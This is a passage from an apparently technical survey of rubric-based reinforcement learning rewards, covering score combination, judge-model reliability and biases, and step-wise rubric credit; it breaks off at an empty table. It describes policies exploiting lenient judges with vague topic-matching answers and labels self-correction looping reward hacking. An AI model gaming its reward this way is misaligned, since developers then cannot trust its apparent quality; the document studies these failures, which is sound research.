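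Safety dimensions can offset one another too. Suppose an agent carries out a harmful request, fails every tool-use criterion, and then writes a proper refusal. With full marks for its arguments, its reward is (−3.0 + 0.5 + 2.5) / 6.0 = 0. An agent that makes no tool calls but fails every response criterion earns 0.17, which is only slightly more, even though the first agent has already done the damage.

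Multiplying the scores prevents the worst cases. Yuan and colleagues score each response for helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$, both between 0 and 1, and use

$$r = h \cdot s$$

as the reward. A response with $h = 1$ and $s = 0$ gets nothing, whereas an equally weighted average would give it 0.5. Some trading remains, because a fully helpful response with a safety score of 0.5 ties with a fully safe one that is half as helpful. In a controlled comparison with refusal training, this approach improved safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and raised helpfulness on malicious ones by more than a point on a four-point scale, counting only safe responses. The two versions differed in their whole safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying.

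A gate is simpler. When Sun and colleagues train the model not to refuse harmless requests, their judge awards 0.2 for each of five criteria but must give 0 if the answer contains harmful content. Without this rule, a harmful answer could still score 0.8. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies a gate to importance categories, setting the reward to zero if a response fails one Essential criterion or only partly meets two.

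The evidence that gates improve training is mixed. The rule-based baseline in the RUBAS experiments is a strict gate on harmful requests, because it requires a refusal and no tool calls. It did worse than the weighted total on Qwen3-8B, but it also lacked the other criteria, so the gate may not be the cause. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) tested a gate on individual reasoning steps, in which a low score for logic or factual accuracy replaced the weighted sum. This gate had no measurable effect on training.

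Group normalisation explains part of the difficulty. *FACES* (2026) compares several ways of combining scores on the same set of emotional-support responses. Critical failures made up 2.4% of the top quarter of responses under a weighted sum and none under a gate. But a critical failure still had the highest advantage in 11.1% of groups under the gate, compared with 14.9% under the weighted sum. If every rollout in a group is unsafe and their rewards differ, GRPO still reinforces the least bad one. A developer who never wants to reinforce a critical failure would have to drop such groups or cap the advantage of any failed rollout at zero.

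## How reliably a judge applies the criteria

A rubric reward is only as accurate as the judge's verdicts. In the bicarbonate example, one disputed verdict on a compound criterion reversed the ranking of two answers. How often a judge makes such mistakes depends on the model, the wording of the criteria and how the developer sets out the request.

### The grading call

In Mahmoud and colleagues' template, each grading call (one request to the judge) contains the user's prompt, any earlier conversation, the policy's response and all the criteria for that prompt. For each criterion, the judge returns a short explanation followed by `true` or `false`, in machine-readable JSON. Their training judges and the stronger judges that check them receive the same template, so any difference in verdicts comes from the models.

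The template requires a response to satisfy every part of a compound criterion, except in lists that follow "such as", "for example" or "including", where one item is enough. A response that mentions only LED bulbs therefore meets a criterion about saving electricity "such as lowering thermostat settings, using LED bulbs, and unplugging idle devices". The exception is sensible, but it can surprise an author who writes "lists the main risks, including bleeding and infection" and wants both.

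Other developers send one criterion per call, ask for the verdict before the explanation, or ask for no explanation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested these choices in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* by training two small policies (1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters) with either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. They scored the trained policies on two medical and two scientific test sets, giving 16 comparisons for each choice. They also compared the judges' verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models.

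Sending a judge all the criteria at once made its verdicts less accurate in seven of eight settings and led to the better policy in only six of 16 comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter judge became more lenient, especially towards criteria in roughly the first half of the list. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

Human markers have a related weakness, the halo effect, in which their general impression of a piece of work influences the marks they give its separate qualities. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, cite it as a reason to judge criteria separately. But when they gave their judges whole rubrics, their main conclusions stayed the same. Mahmoud and colleagues likewise found that grading each criterion in isolation changed agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 points. Judging criteria separately multiplies the number of requests, so it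 seems worthwhile mainly when the judge is small.

In experiments by Zhang, Li and colleagues, putting the judge's verdict before its explanation produced the best or joint-best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons. This included all eight comparisons with the 3-billion-parameter judge but only four of eight with GPT-OSS-20B. The usual reason for putting the explanation first is to make the judge reason before it decides, but the researchers suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate explanation and then follow it. Some of the margins are tiny. In one HealthBench comparison, the three arrangements scored 0.261, 0.262 and 0.261.

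When a judge gives its verdict before its explanation, the explanation can't have led to the verdict, so it may not give the reason the judge failed the response.

### Counting the errors

Suppose an expert and a judge give verdicts on the same 20 criteria. These numbers are invented.

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: met | 5 | 1 |
| Expert: not met | 4 | 10 |

The judge and the expert agree on 15 of 20 verdicts, or 75%. The four criteria that only the judge marked as met are false positives, and the one that only the expert marked as met is a false negative. Some papers report these errors as shares of all verdicts, here 20% and 5%. Others divide false positives by the number of criteria the expert marked as unmet (4/14, or 29%) and false negatives by the number the expert marked as met (1/6, or 17%).

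Agreement can look high even when a judge is useless. A judge that always answered "not met" would agree with this expert 70% of the time.

Macro-F1 makes it harder for a judge to score well by always answering "not met". The F1 for each verdict is twice the number of times both markers gave it, divided by the sum of the two markers' counts for that verdict. For "met" this is 2 × 5 / (6 + 9), or 0.67, and for "not met" it is 2 × 10 / (14 + 11), or 0.80. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.73. The judge that always answers "not met" gets 0 for "met" and 0.82 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

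Chance-corrected agreement subtracts what two markers would achieve by luck. The most common version is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each marker kept the same overall rate of "met" but assigned it at random. The expert's rate is 30% and the judge's is 45%, so $p_e$ is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.55, or 0.52, and kappa is 0.23/0.48, or about 0.48. The constant judge gets exactly 0. For criteria with several levels, researchers often use quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. Confusing a 2 with a 5 then costs nine times as much as confusing a 2 with a 3.

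Researchers use these statistics to compare a judge model's verdicts with its own verdicts on a second run, with other judges' verdicts, or with experts' verdicts. The first comparison measures what researchers on educational marking call intra-rater reliability, and the second measures inter-rater reliability. The third tests whether the verdicts are right. A good result on one comparison doesn't guarantee a good result on another. The constant judge, for example, would repeat itself perfectly even when its verdicts were wrong.

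### Repeat runs, order and wording

A strong judge is very consistent when it grades the same responses more than once. For *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 responses five times. It gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the 510 criteria, and the average kappa between runs was 0.983.

Just four unstable verdicts could affect up to four of the 30 responses. One changed verdict would shift a weighted sum only slightly, but it could reverse the result under a rule that requires every criterion to pass. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, uses such a rule and gives it as a reason for grading the same submissions repeatedly when choosing a judge.

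How a judge is prompted also affects its consistency. Zhang, Li and colleagues requested each verdict five times and found that judges' verdicts were most consistent when they gave no explanation. In seven of eight settings, verdicts were less consistent when one call covered all the criteria.

A judge can reach the same verdict on every run but give different reasons for it. For example, it might find a response too long every time but report a different word count on each run. *The Stability Trap* (2026) therefore measures the stability of verdicts and reasons separately, by grouping the explanations a judge gives for the same criterion on different runs. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out that a judge that always returns the same score may still disagree with people about what the score should be.

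Repeat runs use an identical request, so they can't detect a bias caused by its layout. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested for this bias by changing the order of the score options in the judge's instructions. For a five-point scale, the study used ten orders, such as 1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and 5-4-3-2-1, so that each score appeared in each position twice. Across these orders, a judge that responded only to the text being scored would choose each position 20% of the time.

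Most of the six open models tested as judges favoured options in certain positions. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, choosing the first option 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B was nearly even. Because the direction of the bias depended on the model, a developer can't correct for it without testing the particular judge.

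The order of the criteria, as distinct from the score options, also shifted the scores significantly when one prompt covered several criteria.

The bias from option order doesn't always cancel in a GRPO update, as it would if it raised every rollout's score equally. Changing the order changed which response ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. Averaging over several random orders reduces the effect. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement in agreement with people that ten orders gave. However, three orders triple the number of calls, which adds a lot of compute in training, where the judge already runs on every rollout.

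Rewording a criterion can change the scores too, even when the meaning stays the same. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) compared an original rubric with a paraphrased version and one with the criteria in reverse order, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Scores tended to shift more under methods that gave the judge the raw rubric than under methods that first converted it to a fixed specification or adjusted the scores afterwards. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed instructions tend to make scores steadier across versions of a prompt, but no model in that study was acceptably consistent on every criterion.

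### Agreement with stronger judges

Mahmoud and colleagues tested seven candidate judges on 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote the responses before any rubric training. The reference panel's verdict on each criterion was the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives false positives and false negatives as shares of all verdicts.

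| Judge | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science | False positives, medical | False positives, science | False negatives, medical | False negatives, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 90.4% | 7.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
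| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 13.0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

Panel members agreed with one another on 95% to 97% of verdicts, so GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B come fairly close to the best result we could expect. Among the other models, size doesn't predict performance well. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, did much better than Qwen3-30B-A3B and also beat GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues used as their training judge.

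Qwen3-30B-A3B is a worse judge than its agreement with the panel suggests. When all three panel members had to agree, the untrained policy earned only about 25% of the rubric weight in medicine and 30% in science. A judge that always answered "not met" would therefore agree with the panel on very roughly 70% of verdicts, which is better than Qwen3-30B-A3B in medicine and about the same in science. Nearly all of Qwen3-30B-A3B's errors are false positives, and it gives credit for roughly half of the criteria that the panel rejects.

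GPT-4o-mini's errors are less extreme but still common enough to affect most rewards. If errors are independent, a judge with a 17% error rate has a 0.83^7, or about 27%, chance of getting every verdict right on a rubric of about seven criteria. At GPT-5's medical error rate, the chance is about 58%. Longer rubrics would produce fewer error-free rewards, although each error would count for less in the sum.

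### Agreement with people

Strong models on a panel can all make the same mistake, so Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the panel's judgments with those of medical and science experts. The experts had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field as passed or failed.

| Judge | Macro-F1, medical | Macro-F1, science |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
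| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |

The panel's scores, 79.4 to 81.3, are about as high as the agreement between human graders on HealthBench and on PRBench, a benchmark for professional reasoning. GPT-4o-mini again comes last, but by only three to seven points. The two tests use different statistics, so their gaps aren't directly comparable. The expert test also used different rubrics, and its responses came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. It shows that the panel can grade rubrics competently in general, but doesn't measure its error rate on the 2,000 prompts above.

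Combining the three judges barely helped. When Mahmoud and colleagues counted a criterion as failed only if all three rejected it, the resulting signal reached 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, no better than the best single judge. One would expect a larger gain if the judges made mostly different mistakes.

Other evidence suggests that judges do make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch gave several judges 5,003 pairs of a submission and a criterion, taken from seven benchmarks with human labels. The judges were three inexpensive language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On each of the seven sets with multi-level criteria, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. With Jev, one of the decision models, included, the average weighted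 kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.70 between judges and from 0.18 to 0.53 between judges and human labels.

In the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models repeated its answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors too. High agreement with a panel is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, although some of the shared "errors" may come from noisy labels or from marking conventions missing from the rubric.

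People who mark with rubrics also often disagree. For one of the seven benchmarks, a set of learners' essays, Rao and Callison-Burch compared each human rater's score with the rounded average of the other raters' scores. The two matched exactly 51.4% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.50. On the same essays, the three language models matched the human label only 14% to 30% of the time, while the Decider, the other decision model, matched it 51% of the time in its best configuration.

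The language models did poorly partly because they were harsh, giving lower marks than people did on six of the seven multi-level sets. Marking every essay one level too low would matter little for GRPO, because subtracting the group mean cancels a constant error. But the weighted kappa between this group of judges and people on the essays was only 0.18, and harshness may not fully explain that.

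Comparisons with human raters can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. On answers to questions from the Reddit forum ELI5, human raters matched the average of their colleagues 55.4% of the time, while the language models matched the human labels 65% to 72% of the time. A baseline given only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer scored 68.1%, so a judge can outscore human raters on this test without applying the criteria.

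Judges do not always reach human-level agreement. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which evaluates long reports by research agents, found a macro-F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 between its judges and human annotators on yes-or-no criteria, at least 12 to 17 points below the best agreement between people.

### Three ways to give undue credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false positives from four training runs, two with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and two with GPT-OSS-120B. In each case the training judge had marked a criterion as met and all three panel members had rejected it. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the judge's and the panel's explanations and described in one sentence why the training judge had failed. The researchers grouped these descriptions into three types.

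An invented example shows all three in one response. A user asks how to store insulin, and the policy answers: "Keep unopened insulin in the fridge. Once you open it, it can stay at room temperature for a few weeks." A careless judge might mark each of these criteria as met.

| Type of failure | Share | Criterion | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compound criterion is only partly met | 36.0% | Says to refrigerate unopened insulin and never to freeze it | Any mention of freezing |
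| The judge treats unstated content as stated | 34.6% | Explains that heat makes insulin less effective | The explanation, which the advice only implies |
| The judge matches at the wrong level of detail | 29.4% | States that opened insulin lasts about 28 days at room temperature | The number of days |

Nearly all the errors on compound criteria involve a missing requirement (32.9% of the total), and the rest involve lists with too few items. The judge made these errors even though the grading template requires every part of a compound criterion to be met. Splitting compound criteria, as the wording rules recommend, is probably a better remedy than repeating that instruction, but it could remove at most about a third of these false positives.

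When the judge credited unstated content, it either inferred a claim the response never made (17.9%) or accepted a claim without the required reason, contrast or qualification (16.6%). This is a natural mistake for a language model, which has to fill in unstated content to understand ordinary text. A rubric can discourage it by using the words "explicitly states", although a judge may ignore them too.

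In most of the errors of detail, the judge accepted a response merely because it was on the right topic (21.1%). In the others, it accepted a related concept in place of the right one, as it would if it accepted a discussion of type 2 diabetes when the criterion named type 1.

GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many false positives as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was nearly the same. A better judge makes these mistakes less often but still makes every type. The analysis is partly circular, because GPT-5.4 was one of the judges whose rejections defined the errors, and a smaller model from the same family sorted its descriptions into types. Some cases are also debatable, since a human marker might reasonably accept "a few weeks" for 28 days.

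### Why false positives do more damage than random errors

Suppose a judge's errors are random. It marks an unmet criterion as met with probability $a$ and a met criterion as not met with probability $b$, whatever the response says. The average verdict is then $1-b$ for responses that meet the criterion and $a$ for those that don't, and the difference is

$$(1-b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

A perfect judge has a difference of 1. For the invented verdicts on 20 criteria, $a$ is 0.29 and $b$ is 0.17, so the difference is about 0.55. Random errors weaken the signal and make individual updates noisy, but responses that meet the criterion still score higher on average, so training moves the policy in the right direction over enough rollouts.

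The false positives that Mahmoud and colleagues describe depend on what the response says, which the policy controls, so they are not random in this sense. If a judge accepts any mention of the right topic, the policy can earn the credit every time by mentioning that topic.

Suppose there are four rollouts for the insulin question. One gives the life of opened insulin as 28 days, one gives it as "a few weeks", and two don't mention it. If nothing else varies, an accurate judge's scores produce an advantage of 1.73 for the precise answer and −0.58 for the others. If the judge matches by topic, the precise and vague answers both get +1 and the other two get −1. Training then encourages vagueness as strongly as precision, and a vague answer is easier to produce because it doesn't require knowing the number. Once every rollout is vague, all four pass, every advantage is zero, and training no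 longer pushes the policy to be more specific.

False negatives can also be systematic. A judge might accept only the exact phrase "28 days" and reject "four weeks", which would train the policy to prefer one wording for no good reason. But the response would still have to contain the right information to earn the credit. A false positive, by contrast, gives full credit to a response that does less than the criterion requires, and training can make such responses more common.

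False positives also make up a large share of a judge's credits when the policy is weak. Suppose a policy meets 30% of the criteria, roughly as in the test of the seven judges. On science prompts, GPT-4o-mini would correctly credit about 26% of all criteria and wrongly credit 20%, so around two in five of its credits would be wrong. For GPT-5, about one in eight would be wrong.

A lenient judge can still be useful for comparing responses. Zhang, Li and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct choose the best of several responses from a policy they didn't train. A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the chosen responses above a single ordinary response in all 32 settings. The average gain was 7.8 points when the judge chose among four responses and 17.2 points when it chose among 40. So a model from the same family as the worst judge in the agreement table gave useful rankings,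 which is possible if it was about equally lenient towards all the candidates. However, the stronger judge may have shared some of its errors, and the policy couldn't adapt to them.

### Yes-or-no verdicts and finer scales

*ResearchRubrics* graded the same reports with two possible verdicts and with three, where the third gave partial credit. Agreement with people was 0.72 to 0.76 macro-F1 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to distinguish good work from bad.

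The drop of about 20 points exaggerates the difference between using two verdicts and using three. Random guessing would score about 0.5 with two equally common verdicts but only 0.33 with three, so some drop is inevitable. Macro-F1 also counts mistaking "partly met" for "met" the same as mistaking "not met" for "met", although the first is a smaller error. Still, there is good reason to think that people and judges find the middle verdict harder to agree on.

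Restricting a judge to two options doesn't remove its bias towards a position, either. Xu and colleagues repeated their test with scales of two, three, five and nine levels and found some bias on all of them. For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest with three or five levels and strongest with two or nine.

A finer scale can be better for training even when each judgment is less accurate. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared yes-or-no verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on each criterion. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings agreed less well with the stronger models than yes-or-no verdicts did in all four settings, but led to the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, they did so in only three of eight.

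Their explanation is that ratings produce fewer ties. If four rollouts all meet a criterion, they all get the same yes-or-no verdict, while ratings of 7, 7, 8 and 9 give GRPO differences to reinforce. These extra distinctions are useful only if they reflect real differences in quality, because group normalisation magnifies noise just as much. Ratings were also more consistent across repeated calls in seven of eight settings, which suggests that the judge wasn't choosing numbers at random, but it may have been consistently rewarding something irrelevant.

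These results show that agreement alone is not enough to choose a judge. Agreement measures whether single verdicts are right, but GRPO depends on whether the judge ranks a group of similar responses correctly. A developer can test this directly by having experts rank several responses to the same prompt and comparing their ranking with the judge's.

### Rubrics help small judges most

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether a rubric helps a judge tell a good response from a worse one. They took 3,027 HealthBench prompts with model answers that clinicians had vetted. OpenAI's o3 then wrote a deliberately worse version of each answer, for example by removing a safety warning, adding outdated information or replacing specific advice with generalities. Judges of different sizes rated both versions from 1 to 10, with or without the prompt's rubric. The researchers measured how often the vetted answer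 received the higher rating.

The rubric improved every judge and helped the smallest ones most, which narrowed the gap between them and the larger ones. A plausible reason is that the rubric supplies the knowledge a judge needs to notice what is missing from a medical answer, and small judges have less of it to begin with. Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer also helped, but less.

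The test is easier than judging in training, where rollouts from the same policy are usually more alike. Here, o3 deliberately made one response worse, and the researchers screened out any that weren't clearly worse. Whole-number ratings also produce ties, which count as failures in this test, so some of the improvement may come from the rubric breaking ties between responses that would otherwise both get an 8.

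The training results are less regular. In the earlier comparison of judges on medical data, the rubric helped most with Qwen-7B and hardly at all with Qwen-14B, but it added 0.8 points with the larger Qwen-32B, so the benefit doesn't shrink steadily as judges get bigger. Gunjal and colleagues also write that rubrics made the results more consistent across judges, but the range of scores only narrowed from 3.4 points to 2.9.

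In both experiments, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, so the results show little about how well a small model judges each criterion separately. The agreement table is more relevant to that, and its small judges differed widely. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on about nine verdicts in ten, while Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on fewer than seven in ten.

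## Scoring individual reasoning steps

Basic GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so some steps get the wrong credit or blame. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* measures how often this happens. Before training Qwen3-8B, the researchers collected 1,000 of its solutions to mathematics problems and had a judge model mark each step as correct or wrong.

| Solutions | Number | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
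|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, no wrong step | 194 | 1,012 | 0 |
| Right answer, at least one wrong step | 194 | 566 | 350 |
| Wrong answer, no wrong step | 18 | 101 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, at least one wrong step | 591 | 1,521 | 1,630 |

Half of the solutions with right answers contained at least one wrong step. A reward based only on the answer would encourage the 350 wrong steps in these solutions, which make up 18.2% of all steps in right-answer solutions. It would also discourage 1,622 correct steps in wrong-answer solutions, or 49.9% of the steps in that group. The counts omit three of the 1,000 solutions.

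The 49.9% probably overstates the problem. The judge was told to assume that all earlier steps were correct, so if a solution makes a sign error in step 1 and then does faultless algebra with the wrong sign, the later steps count as correct, although reinforcing them wouldn't do much good. GRPO also penalises a wrong answer only when other rollouts in the group did better, so a problem the policy never solves produces no penalty. In the 18 wrong answers where the judge found no wrong step, it most likely missed a mistake or the solution broke off early.

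### From verdicts to step credit

The paper's method, SRaR (Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards), begins with a rubric for each problem. GPT-5 solves the problem several times, the pipeline checks the answers, and GPT-5 then writes criteria that separate the right solutions from the wrong ones. The average rubric has 7.5 criteria. One checks the final answer, and the others are of three types:

- SUGGEST criteria describe the steps of a standard solution (4.6 per problem on average).
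- PITFALL criteria describe mistakes (1.3 per problem).
- BONUS criteria describe optional insights, such as a much shorter derivation (0.7 per problem).

One training problem gives x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4 and asks for xy + 1/(xy). The SUGGEST criteria are to multiply the two equations, expand the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy), and subtract the 2 from 12 to get 10. The PITFALL is losing the 2 in the expansion. The BONUS is for finding the answer without solving for x and y, which any solution that meets the SUGGEST criteria already does. Solving for x and y first also works, but it earns no credit under these criteria. The researchers show GPT-5 several solutions to avoid favouring a single route, but acknowledge that some bias may remain.

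The policy has to write its solution under numbered step headings. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, reads the whole solution and returns two things for each criterion: whether the solution meets it, and the number of the step most closely associated with it. A solution "meets" a PITFALL criterion by making the mistake. Criterion $j$ then contributes

$$\delta_j = s_j\,\frac{R_\tau}{N_\tau}$$

where $s_j$ is 1 if the solution meets the criterion and 0 if not, $R_\tau$ is a fixed budget for the criterion's type, and $N_\tau$ is the number of criteria of that type. The budgets are 0.8 for SUGGEST, −1.0 for PITFALL and 1.0 for BONUS. With four SUGGEST criteria, two PITFALLs and one BONUS, each SUGGEST is worth 0.2, each PITFALL −0.5 and the BONUS 1.0. The budgets stop a long list of one type from dominating, but they also make this single BONUS worth more than the entire standard solution.

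The credit for a step is the sum over the criteria that the judge attached to it. Suppose that in step 2, one rollout meets two SUGGEST criteria (0.4), another meets one but also falls into a PITFALL (−0.3), and another meets one (0.2). SRaR normalises these credits across the rollouts, as GRPO does with whole rewards:

$$\bar{d}_{k,i} = \frac{d_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $d_{k,i}$ is the credit for step $k$ in rollout $i$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the credits for step $k$. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.29, so the three credits become 1.02, −1.36 and 0.34. Every token in the step receives its rollout's normalized credit, added to the rollout's outcome advantage, which depends on whether the answer is right (90% of the outcome reward) and whether the format is correct (10%).

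If the first two rollouts reach the right answer and the last one doesn't, the tokens in step 2 get these totals:

| Rollout | Answer | Credit for step 2 | Normalised | Outcome advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.4 | 1.02 | 0.71 | 1.73 |
| B | right | −0.3 | −1.36 | 0.71 | −0.65 |
| C | wrong | 0.2 | 0.34 | −1.41 | −1.07 |

Training now discourages B's faulty step even though B's answer is right. It still discourages C's correct step, but less than before. How much less depends on how many rollouts in the group are right. If seven in eight are right, the failure's outcome advantage is −2.65, which a good step can hardly offset. If only one in eight is right, each failure's outcome advantage is −0.38, and one modestly good step is enough to make the total positive.

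### Accuracy, faithful reasoning and looping

The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen3 and averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. The outcome-only baseline was DAPO, a refined version of GRPO. Response-level rubric training used the same rubrics, judge and data as SRaR, but gave each response a single score.

| Reward | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.40 | 54.63 |
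| Outcome only (DAPO) | 67.26 | 72.31 |
| Rubric, one score per response | 68.96 | 73.06 |
| Rubric, scored by step | 72.53 | 75.81 |

Scoring by step added 3.57 points on the smaller model and 2.75 on the larger one, about two to four times what the response-level rubric added to the outcome reward. When the researchers replaced SRaR's judge with either Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct or the much smaller Qwen3-4B, the gain on the smaller model fell to about two points over a response-level policy that kept the original judge.

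The explanation for the gain is less certain than the gain itself. On the 8B model, benchmarks with more steps per solution improved more, which the researchers take as evidence that credit for steps matters most in long solutions. The 32B model doesn't fit this pattern. Minerva has the shortest solutions, averaging 1.6 steps, and its score didn't improve on the 8B model but rose 6.62 points on the 32B model. Minerva and Olympiad Bench account for about 85% of the 32B model's total gain, and both were scored on a single attempt per problem. The model's scores on the other four benchmarks each rose by less than one point.

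Training with BONUS criteria alone also gave a puzzling result. The 8B model scored 70.89, 3.63 points above outcome-only training, even though the rubric would have had no effect in most groups. A third of the problems have no BONUS criterion, and in a sample of 100 rollouts, right solutions met only 12.5% of the BONUS criteria and wrong ones met none. Either rare credit has a large effect, or scores differ by a few points for reasons unrelated to the rubric.

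The differences are smaller on code. SRaR beat response-level scoring by 0.18 to 1.47 points on four benchmarks. Compared with outcome-only training, it scored 1.86 points higher on LiveCodeBench, about the same on two others and 0.65 points lower on the fourth.

The paper also reports a "faithful reasoning rate", the share of attempts with both a right answer and no wrong step. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, this rose from 34.5% (10 of 29 attempts) with response-level scoring to 46.7% (14 of 30) with SRaR. The difference is four problems and could easily be chance. None of SRaR's 14 right answers contained a wrong step, compared with two of 12 for the response-level policy. The paper describes SRaR as the only model with this property, but the untrained model's four right answers had no wrong steps either. The judge could also see the correct answer, which may have made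 it lenient towards steps that led to it.

The result on self-correction looping is based on more data, with 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems. A looping policy keeps restarting or rechecking its work without settling on an answer. On a problem about seating people in a row of chairs, the response-level policy corrected itself 63 times and ran out of space before answering. An attempt counted as looping if it contained more than 20 self-correction phrases, more than one step 1, a repeated step heading, or more than 10% duplicate paragraphs.

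| Policy | Looping attempts | Self-correction phrases per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.8% | 0.9 |
| Rubric, one score per response | 48.1% | 25.4 |
| Rubric, scored by step | 26.5% | 14.8 |

The researchers regard looping as a form of reward hacking, in which response-level rubrics reward visible effort such as rechecking and the policy learns to produce more of it. But the untrained policy looped most, and response-level training lowered the rate. Response-level training did greatly increase self-corrections, and SRaR increased them by less. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained only on outcomes, so it can't show whether the rubric or reinforcement learning in general caused the increase. The policy trained with SRaR looped much less than the one trained with response-level scoring on the same rubric.

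### Whether one step 2 is comparable with another

SRaR compares steps by their number, which assumes that step 2 serves roughly the same purpose in every rollout. Suppose one rollout completes two of four SUGGEST criteria in step 1 and the other two in step 2, while another restates the problem in step 1 and completes all four in step 2. Both solutions are faultless, but their credits for step 2 are 0.4 and 0.8, which normalise to −1 and +1. Only the first rollout has any criteria attached to step 1, so there is no other credit to compare it with and its normalised credit for that step is zero. Training therefore discourages the solution that spreads its work over two steps.

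The paper acknowledges that a policy could pack several operations into one step, but argues that this would make the reward coarser rather than larger. In the example, however, packing raises the advantage.

When the researchers removed the normalisation, the policy began to put its whole solution under a single heading, in one case over 4,000 tokens, and average accuracy fell to 56.76. Without normalisation, criteria that every rollout meets still push the policy towards the steps that meet them, and subtracting a mean removes that push. The experiment shows that step credits need a baseline, but an average over all steps might have worked as well as a separate average for each step number.

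The judge must also attach each criterion to the right step. Two of the researchers checked 664 of its decisions and agreed with its verdicts 89.3% of the time. When both they and the judge named a step, they agreed on which one 80.7% of the time. The judge chose the same step 99.7% of the time when it repeated the task, so averaging over more runs wouldn't remove most of its mistakes about steps. Omissions are even harder to place, because if a solution leaves out a derivation, the judge may find no relevant step, and the formula then assigns the criterion to no step.

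*FaithMed*, whose policy answers medical questions by searching for evidence, compares steps by situation rather than by step number. It groups steps with similar contexts and retrieved documents, using a text-similarity threshold of 0.8, and normalises scores within each group. This makes the comparison fairer, but once two rollouts have retrieved different documents, their later steps may not match any others, and a step alone in its group gets no process signal.

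FaithMed's criteria follow five parts of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient, and assessing the overall reasoning. The criteria are assigned by a rule based on the type of step, so the judge doesn't have to choose which ones apply. For example, the judge applies the "acquire" criteria to searches and the "assess" criteria to final answers.

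Clinicians helped write 26 initial criteria to be used for every question. A language model then scored 300 reasoning traces with them. The procedure merged criteria whose verdicts had a correlation above 0.70 in absolute value, rewrote those that were inapplicable more than 80% of the time, and removed those that traces met more than 95% or less than 5% of the time. A medical expert reviewed the 15 criteria that remained. The removal rule resembles the advice to write criteria that about half of responses fail.

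The researchers trained two small Qwen3 models, with and without first fine-tuning them on successful traces from the larger model DeepSeek-R1. The table gives their average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks.

| Reward | 1.7B | 4B | 1.7B, fine-tuned first | 4B, fine-tuned first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
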